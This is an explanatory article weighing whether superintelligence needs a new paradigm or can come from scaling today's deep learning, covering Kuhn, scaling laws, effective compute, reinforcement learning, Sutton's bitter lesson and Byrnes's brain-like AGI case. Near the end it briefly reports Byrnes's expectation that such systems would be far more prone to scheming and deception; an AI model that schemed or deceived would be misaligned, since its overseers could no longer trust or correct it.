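# Could superintelligence come from new physics or new mathematics, and how should claims of unannounced breakthroughs be weighed?

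## What counts as a new paradigm, and what is being claimed

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would outperform both individual people and large organisations across nearly all cognitive work. Some researchers expect it to grow out of the methods behind today's chatbots and coding agents. Others think those methods will stall and that something fundamentally different will have to replace them, such as a new way for machines to learn, new mathematics, or a physical effect that present computers do not exploit. Occasionally someone claims to have already made such a breakthrough but publishes nothing that others could test.

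People on every side of this argument talk about a "new paradigm", and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

### From AGI to ASI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a nearer milestone than superintelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, places it at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Current models already beat people at many tasks, so the first AGI would be well above human level in some areas.

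Their bar for ASI is much higher. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, doesn't qualify because it does only one thing. An ASI would have to beat large, well-coordinated groups of experts at virtually everything people do. They imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better in roughly a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because experts with unlimited technology could build an ASI first and have it do the task. A system that matched experts in every field without surpassing them would fall between the two definitions. Someone who promises superintelligence is therefore promising a system that can outdo an entire research field.

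Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI. Developers could keep scaling, training larger models on more data with more computing power. They could find a new paradigm. Large numbers of AGI systems could work together and achieve as a group what none could alone, much as companies do. Or AI could do more and more of AI research, with each generation of systems speeding up work on the next, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. These routes can run at the same time, and automated researchers might well find the new paradigm. Only scaling has a track record that forecasters can fit a model to. Genewein and colleagues consider predicting a true paradigm shift "near impossible", but add that this is no reason to dismiss that route.

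All four routes start from AGI, but much of the public disagreement is about the progress needed to reach it. On that question, the authors see a relatively broad consensus that today's approach will not be enough without changes.

### How today's systems are made

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. To train one, a computer runs an example through the network, measures how wrong the output is, and shifts every connection strength slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. This procedure is called gradient descent. Deep learning applies it to networks with many layers.

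The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, is one layout for such a network. At each point in a text, it compares that point with earlier ones to determine which matter for what comes next. The computation these comparisons require grows with the square of the text's length, which is one reason people look for other layouts. A large language model (LLM) is a network, today nearly always a transformer, that developers first train to predict text and then train further to carry out tasks.

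In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how bad these predictions are. If the network gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −log p, and the pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. With logarithms to base 2, the loss for a token is 1 bit if the network gave it a probability of one half, 2 bits if one quarter, and 0 if the network gave it a probability of 1. Perplexity is the same measure in another form, 2 raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, which matches the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

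Developers measure loss on text that they kept out of training, because a network could score well on its training text from memory. OpenAI, for instance, has scored 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on one fixed sample of its own code, and Cotra and Denain (2026) examine those scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, a change that kept the predictor would hardly count as a new paradigm.

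To turn a good text predictor into a useful assistant, developers then use reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward instead of by imitation of examples. At first, the rewards mostly came from people, who chose the answers they preferred. Increasingly, developers set the model tasks with answers that a program can check, such as code or a mathematical proof. Training strengthens whatever produced an answer that passes, and the model adjusts and tries again after one that fails. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, this method accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. Genewein and colleagues note that over the past year the later stages of training have begun to match and overtake pretraining in computing power used.

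After training, a model's connection strengths stay fixed, but it can still give better answers by using extra computation to write out intermediate steps first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such "reasoning systems" have improved most in mathematics, coding and science.

As of December 2026, systems built with this recipe can carry out large projects with little supervision. Genewein and colleagues list translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, drafting patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, and proving open problems in mathematics. The systems still fail in odd ways. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, quotes Theo Browne, who tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and found it good at managing many subordinate agents on long tasks. But two hours into building a video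 game level, the model stopped to ask Browne a question about internal file names that no user could have answered.

### What Kuhn meant by the word

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, made "paradigm" famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he used the word narrowly for an exemplar, a concrete achievement that later researchers take as their model, such as Newton's *Principia* or Lavoisier's use of the chemical balance. He also used it broadly for everything a scientific community shares: its theories, instruments, techniques and values. Scientists working under a paradigm do "normal science", solving puzzles by familiar methods. When enough troublesome results resist those methods, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and rival approaches multiply. A revolution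 follows if one of the rivals replaces it.

The shared core of today's AI methods is deep neural networks trained by gradient descent on large amounts of data. A paradigm shift would replace all or a large part of that core with something that works on a different principle.

Kuhn's own usage does not settle how large a change must be to count as a new paradigm. The philosopher Margaret Masterman counted twenty-one senses of "paradigm" in his book. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* divides his revolutions into major ones, such as the move from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred universe, and minor ones, such as the discovery of X-rays. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin rejected the sharp line between normal and revolutionary periods and proposed gradual evolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn conceded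 in 1983 that change looks more revolutionary to a historian who jumps across centuries than it did to Galileo, who worked in smaller steps.

The line between extending a paradigm and replacing it is also unclear in AI. Genewein and colleagues try to separate "evolutions" of the present paradigm, such as longer memory or learning that continues after release, from true shifts, such as completely novel architectures or training procedures. Yet models that carry an internal simulation of the world appear on both lists. Replacing the transformer more or less does too, because they treat Mamba, a rival architecture whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, as an evolution. It seems better to ask how much a proposal changes than whether it counts as a paradigm shift.

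Kuhn held that a new paradigm must solve most of the anomalies that brought down the old one and keep nearly all of its power to solve quantitative problems, though it may lose some explanations. By that standard, a method that learned from a thousandth of the data that LLMs need but could not write software would be a remarkable discovery, but it would not replace LLMs, at least until someone extended it.

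Kuhn's account also applies to secret work, though he was not writing about secrecy. An exemplar in his sense is an achievement that other people build on, so a method kept private cannot be a paradigm, even if it is a good one. In 1900 Max Planck derived a law of radiation without seeing himself as a revolutionary, and it took others two and a half decades of deeper work to make the result a pillar of quantum theory. Many philosophers therefore think that only later generations can judge whether something was a revolution.

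### How far back a successor would branch off

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests gauging the size of a change by setting out the main steps towards present LLMs as a family tree and asking which of them would be the last common ancestor of LLMs and AGI.

| Date | Step | What it brought |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | Connections that adjust with experience, in place of hand-written rules |
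| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron | Several layers of units |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | Many layers, with far more data and computing power |
| 2017 | Transformer and LLM | The present network layout |
| 2022 | Chat training | Reinforcement learning from people's preferences |
| 2024 | Reasoning | Intermediate steps and extra computation before an answer |

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, would put the fork between 2010 and 2017, because he thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning, but not an LLM. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Alexander doubts that the fork lies much earlier. He argues that AGI will very likely use a neural network because the human brain is one, and that deep learning seems a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on a computer.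 The brain shows that a neural network can be enough for general intelligence, but not that one is necessary, and anyone with a radically different design will dispute that it is.

Ideas also cross from one branch to another, which a tree cannot show. Researchers had described a central algorithm of reinforcement learning by the 1980s, and DeepMind used the approach in 2017 to master several board games without human examples, years before it became a standard part of LLM training. A successor could also arise by borrowing from another branch. Yuan Cao, whose company Unreasonable Labs works on scientific discovery, told Transformer that he wants to integrate the language model with a "symbolic procedure", one that manipulates explicit concepts, which would barely count as a fork on Alexander's tree.

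The depth of the fork still matters in practice, because a late branch can use today's chips, software and data, while an early one may have to do without them. Genewein and colleagues point out that people may recognise a new paradigm only once it runs at large scale, but reaching that scale first takes heavy investment in tools that may not suit it. Alexander is less worried about delay, and he derives a 25% chance from the dates in his tree that an advance as big as deep learning will come within five years.

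### Four different claims

The most modest claim is to have a new network design. The company Pathway is working on models that reason in "latent space", meaning in the network's internal numbers instead of in written words. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, is the guest in *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026). OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures. A new design can be valuable and still use gradient descent, large datasets and most of the other existing methods and tools.

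A new learning principle is a more fundamental change, because it alters what the network learns from or what it is trained to do. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn entirely from their own experience, with no human data to imitate. LeCun wants networks to predict an abstract summary of what happens next rather than individual words or pixels. Both would keep neural networks but discard the predictor of human text that Pachocki treats as central.

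Claims of new mathematics are harder to place. A theorem might yield a faster way to train an ordinary transformer, in which case the family tree barely changes. Or someone may mean a theory of intelligence itself, and here there is a sobering precedent. AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives simpler ones more weight. Averaged over all computable tasks with that same weighting, no other agent can expect a higher reward. But no computer can run AIXI, and the known approximations remain impractical. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately tell anyone how to build an engine. A correct and deep result about intelligence can therefore exist for years without producing a machine. (AI systems that prove new theorems are another matter again: there the mathematics is the output.)

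New physics is the most radical of the four. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that understanding consciousness may require physics that nobody has yet worked out, perhaps involving processes that no computer could simulate. If intelligence depended on such processes, no step in Alexander's tree would be the right place to branch off, because everything in it runs on ordinary computers. AI that models known physics is a different thing. AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026) covers a company building such AI, Accelerated Understanding, which unveiled what it calls a different type of AI model in August. According to 凤凰网's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, the system predicts how physical phenomena change in space and time, and it uses "neural operators" in place of a transformer. It is therefore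 a new network design for familiar physics. Chips that compute with analogue signals or imitate neurons also rely on physics that engineers already understand.

### Whether a shift is likely, and whether to believe a claimant

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing on the way to AGI at roughly 50%, Transformer reports. That estimate is about the field and gives almost no support to any particular person's claim to have found a missing idea, since the ideas may still be undiscovered or someone else may have them. If fifty people each say that they alone hold the one missing idea, at least forty-nine are wrong, even if the idea certainly exists. It is therefore consistent to think a shift very likely and disbelieve everyone who now claims to have made it.

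The two judgements draw on different evidence. The first depends on trends in loss, the known weaknesses of LLMs and the history of earlier advances. The second depends on what the person has shown, to whom, and how earlier claims of the kind turned out. Investors evidently take the general possibility seriously, but the amount a company raises is a poor guide to whether it is right. Silver raised over $1 billion with no product and little prospect of one soon, and at least one competing start-up will not tell anyone what it is doing. Once a company releases a model, customers can run it and no longer have to take the founder's word for what it does. For example, *ChatGPT pioneer launches Jev model for programmatic logic* (Daws, 2026) reports that TypeSafe, a company whose founder helped to invent ChatGPT, worked in secret until September 2026 and then launched a model for automating decisions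 inside software.

A claimant can also be right that a new method works but wrong that it will lead to ASI. For example, someone might show in a fair test that their network design beats the transformer, yet have no evidence that it will produce ASI.

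## The view that today's deep learning will get there by improvement

If Demis Hassabis is right that there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, there is about the same chance that none are. People who expect today's methods to be enough think today's models still need to improve. They expect developers to keep improving them in familiar ways, with more computing power, better data, more reinforcement learning and steady technical refinements.

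Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has held a strong version of this view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He explained the hypothesis to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei*. It holds that clever new techniques matter much less than a few basic factors: the amount of computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that still works at enormous scale, such as predicting text or earning rewards. Two more factors on his list concern keeping the arithmetic stable. Amodei is not neutral, because his company sells models built this way, but he adopted the view years before the company existed.

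On this view, the step from AGI to superintelligence may not need a new idea either. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than the first ones did. They find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence, even if no single copy were more intelligent than a person. For them, the central question may be whether scaling can continue long enough, since the money, technology and natural resources behind it would also have to grow by many orders of magnitude.

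Genewein and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run, combines a predictor with a planner, and recent work suggests that the predictor could in principle account for most of the agent's ability. Training a huge network to predict varied text is arguably a practical way to approximate that predictor, and the approximation improves with scale. Developers would then need to add planning. Genewein and colleagues call the argument incomplete and do not rule out a basic shortcoming appearing soon.

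### The scaling law

The best-known evidence for this view is a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text. The smallest had 70 million parameters (connection strengths) and the largest more than 16 billion. They then fitted this formula to the final pretraining losses:

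L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

| Symbol | Meaning | Value fitted in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| L | Pretraining loss | |
| E | Loss that even a perfect predictor would have | 1.69 |
| N | Number of parameters in the model | |
| D | Number of tokens in the training text | |
| A and a | Size of the penalty for a finite model, and how fast it shrinks as N grows | 406.4 and 0.34 |
| B and b | Size of the penalty for finite training, and how fast it shrinks as D grows | 410.7 and 0.28 |

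E is above zero because several words could often come next in a text, and no predictor could be certain which. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which developers can lower. Hoffmann and colleagues used natural logarithms, so their E of 1.69 is about 2.4 bits per token.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, because for each of the D tokens, each of the N parameters needs about two operations to make the prediction and four more to work out the correction. On a fixed budget, a larger model must therefore be trained on less text. The best division of the budget is where a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b, since shifting a little between size and data then no longer lowers the loss. If developers always divide the budget this way, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)), where C is the computing power used, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling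 Laws* (2024) sets out.

The 2022 exponents are historical, but they show how the law works. With them, ab/(a+b) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the computing power allows a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text, which multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.154, or about 0.70, a cut of 30%. A reducible loss of 0.25 would drop to about 0.18 after one tenfold increase and 0.12 after two, while the total loss would go from 1.94 to 1.87 to 1.81. Halving the reducible part takes about 90 times the computing power. Optimists can point out that the loss keeps falling, and pessimists that each further 30% cut in the reducible part takes ten times as much computing power as the one before.

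The exact numbers are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. They got exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, and an E of 1.82. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding b to 0.28 had made the fit worse. With the corrected exponents, ten times the computing power cuts the reducible loss by about 34%. The change in E matters more for estimating how much room for improvement is left, because the change is about half as large as the entire reducible loss that the 2022 formula gives for Chinchilla, the biggest model Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

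DeepMind researchers built Chinchilla to test their advice on dividing a computing budget between model size and training text. Previous advice had been to use most of any extra computing on size. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Gopher, an earlier model with the same computing budget, had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tests, and by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge. Chinchilla was still a transformer trained by gradient descent, so this large gain came from using the existing method better.

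Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this follows when a and b are nearly equal. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for much longer because it is cheaper to run.

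A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes fresh text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a term for overfitting, which occurs when a model sees the same examples too often and learns their quirks instead of the general pattern. The new formula gave the most accurate extrapolations to more computing power or data in 16 of 18 tests. It reduces to the 2022 formula when data is plentiful and the model sees each example once.

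Lower loss also does not lead to new abilities in a simple way. According to Genewein and colleagues, scaling laws have predicted capabilities well over limited ranges, but simple versions have sometimes failed. Nobody knows whether ten times the computing power will add a fixed amount of capability or multiply it.

### Growth in effective compute

Developers can get more from the scaling law without spending more, because chips and algorithms also improve. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly rates: computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms, mostly through many small changes, cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third.

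1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to a tenfold increase each year in effective compute, meaning physical computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The first two factors alone multiply to 3.75, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in computing power for the largest training runs. If all the growth went into training, reducible loss would fall 30% each year under the 2022 scaling law, or almost two thirds in three years. In practice, some of the growth goes into running models.

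Genewein and colleagues think the hardware factor is probably the least uncertain, and six decades of data support it. The algorithmic factor is the hardest to measure, partly because the leading laboratories do not publish their gains. Estimates range from threefold to sixfold a year, and using six instead of three would double the total to 22.5.

Spending is the hardest factor to project. If it grew 2.5-fold a year for ten years, it would multiply about 9,500 times. Even starting from $100 billion a year, it would reach nearly $1,000 trillion, several times the annual output of the world economy. The DeepMind team's figure for a decade of unbroken trends, a ten-billionfold increase in effective compute, is therefore more an illustration of exponential growth than a plausible forecast.

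By their estimate, even if spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still cut the cost of running a fixed task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Today's most expensive abilities would become cheap, but that alone would not produce a more capable system.

### Getting past the limit of human text

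More money and chips can't increase the supply of human writing. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Under the scaling law, if developers spent ten times Chinchilla's budget on a larger model but kept the same 1.4 trillion tokens, the reducible loss would fall by about 18% instead of 30%. About two thirds of the original reducible loss comes from the data term, so it would remain however large they made the model.

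Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks offers a way round this. The model's own attempts become training data, so the supply depends on computing power instead of on how much people have written. Imitation training rewards a model for matching what a person wrote, but here a program checks the answer and accepts any solution that works, including one nobody has thought of. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 board-game system, became superhuman by playing against itself.

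The results so far are good. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic sees the same scaling in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, across a wide variety of tasks. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, which it trained without imitating a stronger model's outputs, kept improving over many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came entirely from later training. On an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, o3 scored 147 in April 2025, GPT-5 scored 150 in August, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 159 the following March.

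Amodei and Microsoft AI both call the gains from reinforcement learning "log-linear", meaning that performance rises by a fixed amount each time training is multiplied by a fixed factor. If going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 adds five points, the next five points require going from 10,000 to 100,000. Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage of text but still has diminishing returns. Patel pointed out that it also has no publicly known scaling law like the one for pretraining.

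Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable way to check answers, and there is none for a novel or a plan for a mission to Mars. Amodei expects skills to carry over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, and says this already happens. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sweep of the web and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices in a roughly sensible way. He expects the same as developers extend reinforcement learning from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. Yet he admits to some fundamental uncertainty about uncheckable tasks, even over long periods. That uncertainty matters a great deal for ASI, which by definition must excel at nearly everything, including work that no program can check.

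Patel asked why companies build separate training environments for individual office programs if models generalise so well. Amodei replied that the aim is breadth, as it was with web text, and not to teach every skill one by one. He conceded that the amount of data models need is puzzling, since they train on trillions of tokens and no person ever sees that many words. He guessed that this doesn't matter, because a model starts from random numbers while evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain.

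### The bitter lesson

The historical argument for this view comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. Researchers kept building their own knowledge into their systems. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and simpler methods that could use more computing power overtook those systems.

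Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton argues that this happens because computing gets exponentially cheaper, but researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use unlimited computing power.

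Sutton picked these examples to make a point, and he did not count cases on the other side. Genewein and colleagues add that giving more computing power to a naive search fails on nearly every serious problem, including chess. The breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently, for instance with a learned estimate of which positions are promising. Sutton would probably accept this, since he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, that AI does need sophisticated algorithms, as long as they scale with computing power. Amodei calls his own hypothesis basically the same as the bitter lesson, but he goes further than Sutton by saying that cleverness matters little.

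Sutton does not think the bitter lesson favours LLMs in the long run. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that LLMs learn to mimic people and have no goal of their own, so nothing in their training defines a right thing to say. They use enormous computing power, he said, but they are also a way of building in human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. In the Sequoia Capital interview he calls LLMs both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They were a scientific breakthrough, he says, but skilful use of language is only "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He has since co-founded Oak Lab to build systems that learn from experience.

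Patel suggested that developers could start with an LLM and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that people who begin with human knowledge have always become locked into it. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks seems to answer part of his complaint, since it gives the model a goal and a right answer. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can calculate the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of physical actions by trying them. The bitter lesson therefore supports the LLM approach only if LLM training can extend well beyond human text and problems that a program can check.

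### If scaling stalls

Even someone who shares Sutton's doubts can expect progress to continue at the same pace. In May 2026 Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that laboratories would switch to a new paradigm if LLMs stopped turning more computing power into better results. Until then, he says, they won't risk pursuing anything else. He expects the switch to bring a few months of confusion while they try out rival proposals they already have "lying around", after which scaling would resume from where it left off. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the laboratories now have the computing power.

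Deep learning has absorbed changes in method before. The web page *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning about superintelligence, recalls the old objection that LLMs could not carry out long chains of reasoning. Developers now have them write out long chains, then review and extend them. When OpenAI had trouble with pretraining, it made progress through reinforcement learning until it had fixed the problem. The past decade's growth in effective compute also continued without a break when the transformer arrived. But all these changes kept neural networks and gradient descent, so they show only that the field can absorb a new method within deep learning, which is a late branch of Alexander's family tree.

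Different earlier branches could reuse different resources from today's deep learning. A new training objective would probably run on today's chips, but spiking neurons or analogue computing, which Genewein and colleagues also mention as possible shifts, could need different hardware. A system that learns from its own experience would have less use for large collections of human text. Engineers who can run huge computing clusters would still be valuable, though researchers might have to learn a new field. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder, plans to hire slowly, mostly from people who have thought about his approach for years.

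Javed also gives a reason to doubt that a successor would start out as capable as the LLMs it replaced. He told Sequoia Capital that developers could not just apply Oak Lab's algorithms to an existing model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, because it has to learn how to learn along with everything else. He says results would almost certainly get worse before they got better, and that the big laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that. He has an interest in saying so because he founded a competitor, and the laboratories would have much less to lose by switching once LLMs had stalled. Still, Alexander agrees that they will avoid such bets until then. If so, nobody may have tested the existing ideas at large scale by that point, and a few months looks optimistic.

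A successor could also start well ahead of LLMs. If it needed only a hundredth of the computing power to match the best LLM, that would equal two years of progress at tenfold growth a year. A laboratory that already had suitable chips could gain most of that in one large training run, and the trend would then jump instead of continuing smoothly.

Laboratories also have to know about an idea before they can absorb it. If someone has found the missing method and keeps it secret, the laboratories will have to discover it themselves.

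## The view that a different learning method will replace it

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks there is a far better learning method that nobody has found yet. Once someone finds it, he expects a small team to be able to use it to build superintelligence on cheap hardware. He made this case in June 2025 in *Foom & Doom 1*. ("Foom" is slang for an AI going from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months.) He calls the AI he expects "brain-like AGI" because it would use learning principles like those of the human brain.

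### The brain as proof that it can be done

Byrnes does not count LLMs as AGI. In 2025, he gave the example that no AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. People have done this, so some algorithm can. He expects LLMs never will, whatever further training and supporting software developers add, because he thinks they are the wrong kind of algorithm.

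Byrnes thinks the right kind of learning algorithm is in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of characteristic cells and connections. He believes the whole sheet runs more or less one algorithm, which starts from random settings and learns to see, speak, plan and reason. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but the theories contradict one another, and the simulations based on them are simple and unimpressive. He argues that if one theory were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that did everything the cortex does.

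Byrnes also argues that even if his account of the cortex is wrong, the innate part of the brain's algorithm must fit in our DNA. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds and so worth 2 bits, which makes about 750 megabytes for the entire body. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, far too many for DNA to specify the strength of each, so DNA can only encode how to grow a brain that then learns. Byrnes adds that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, and that humans went on to invent farming, science, computers and rockets without any change in brain design.

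The genome limits how complicated the innate algorithm can be, but the limit is loose. The core code that defines and trains an LLM takes up far less than the genome's 750 megabytes. Even a short description can take a very long time to find. One commenter on the post guessed that only about a megabyte of DNA codes for the brain, but pointed out that this doesn't mean anyone can read it.

Byrnes thinks such an AI would also learn new kinds of work differently from LLMs. He says people who expect LLMs to reach AGI typically imagine preparing an AI to run a restaurant by collecting emails and files from successful restaurateurs, or by building a simulated restaurant for reinforcement learning. Human restaurant owners, he argues, never needed that. The world's 8 billion people share basically one brain design, and a person who wants to run a restaurant or steer an unfamiliar robot works out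 how. A commenter replied that the difference hardly matters if AI systems can do the preparation themselves, quickly and cheaply. Byrnes answered that the preparation is often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the data don't exist.

### His numbers

Byrnes offers all of these figures as guesses.

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Hardware for human-level AGI, including its training | Something like one gaming graphics chip (GPU) |
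| Computing power for training | A thousandth of what LLMs used in 2022 |
| Training time on about ten data-centre GPUs | A couple of weeks |
| Research work between "seemingly irrelevant" and ASI | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for that work | 0 to 2 years |
| Time until AGI | Probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 |

Byrnes's computing figures are consistent with each other. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip Byrnes has in mind, can do about 10^15 operations a second, so ten of them would need 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. But a human-level system may need more computation than this. Byrnes bases his estimate largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and does not defend it in the post.

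Byrnes's boldest figure is the 0 to 30 person-years. He says *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, puts the same stretch at millions of person-years. His estimate is so much lower because he thinks LLMs get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but gives them no obvious way to go beyond what people already know. Brain-like AGI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and would look useless for most of its development. But he argues that a method that could reach human level could improve further with more training and little extra research. Developers could then add neurons, raise the speed, run many copies and merge what the copies learned. If they got stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience papers whose details would now make sense.

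Byrnes's claim depends heavily on where he starts counting, which is when a method first does something impressive that LLMs cannot do and so stops being "seemingly irrelevant." As LLMs improve, a new method must do more to reach that point, which leaves less progress to make between there and ASI. His claim is therefore easier to satisfy in late 2026 than when he made it. It also excludes the work needed to reach the starting point, which he agrees could be considerable.

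If his numbers are right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train an ASI once they knew the method. A lack of money or a data centre would then be no reason to doubt someone who claimed to have the method.

### Four objections he anticipated

Byrnes argues that a much more powerful learning method could exist even though nobody has found it. He concedes that hugely profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but gives wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat as exceptions. Some ideas are also simple only in hindsight, such as Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about cause and effect. Byrnes compares the search for a better method to the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when he wrote. Suitcase wheels are weak support, since few people were looking for them, while thousands of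 well-funded researchers are looking for better learning methods. Byrnes relies mostly on the cortex, which shows that there is still something to find.

He also considers the possibility that LLMs will reach ASI before any other method is ready. He disagrees, but says he won't argue the point in the post. This leaves a large gap in his case, because the brain shows that another method is possible, not that LLMs can't reach ASI.

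Byrnes disagrees with people who accept that a new method may come but expect it to be "just" another variety of machine learning. He thinks "just" understates the difference. Transformers and the older networks they replaced already differ in how much they gain from extra computing power, and he expects a much larger difference next time. He also expects the new systems to be far more prone to scheming and deception.

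Finally, LLM agents might discover the new method themselves. Byrnes predicted that LLMs would help only as search engines and programming tools do. That prediction looks weaker than it did in 2025, because AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics. Finding a replacement for the method they are built on may be harder. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs Convergent Research, told Transformer that a scaled-up LLM might invent a way for AI to keep learning after release, but he doubts that LLMs will move beyond the current paradigm soon. Byrnes isn't sure he cares who makes the discovery, since he is concerned with what the world will be like afterward.

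### What his readers replied

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote one of the most detailed replies under Byrnes's post. He expects people to get an inefficient version of any new method first, run it on a huge cluster and perhaps combine it with LLMs. He thinks someone would have used a far bigger system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also argues that a method with a simple core won't necessarily be quick to develop, since LLMs took years even though a 30-page guide could explain much of how they work.

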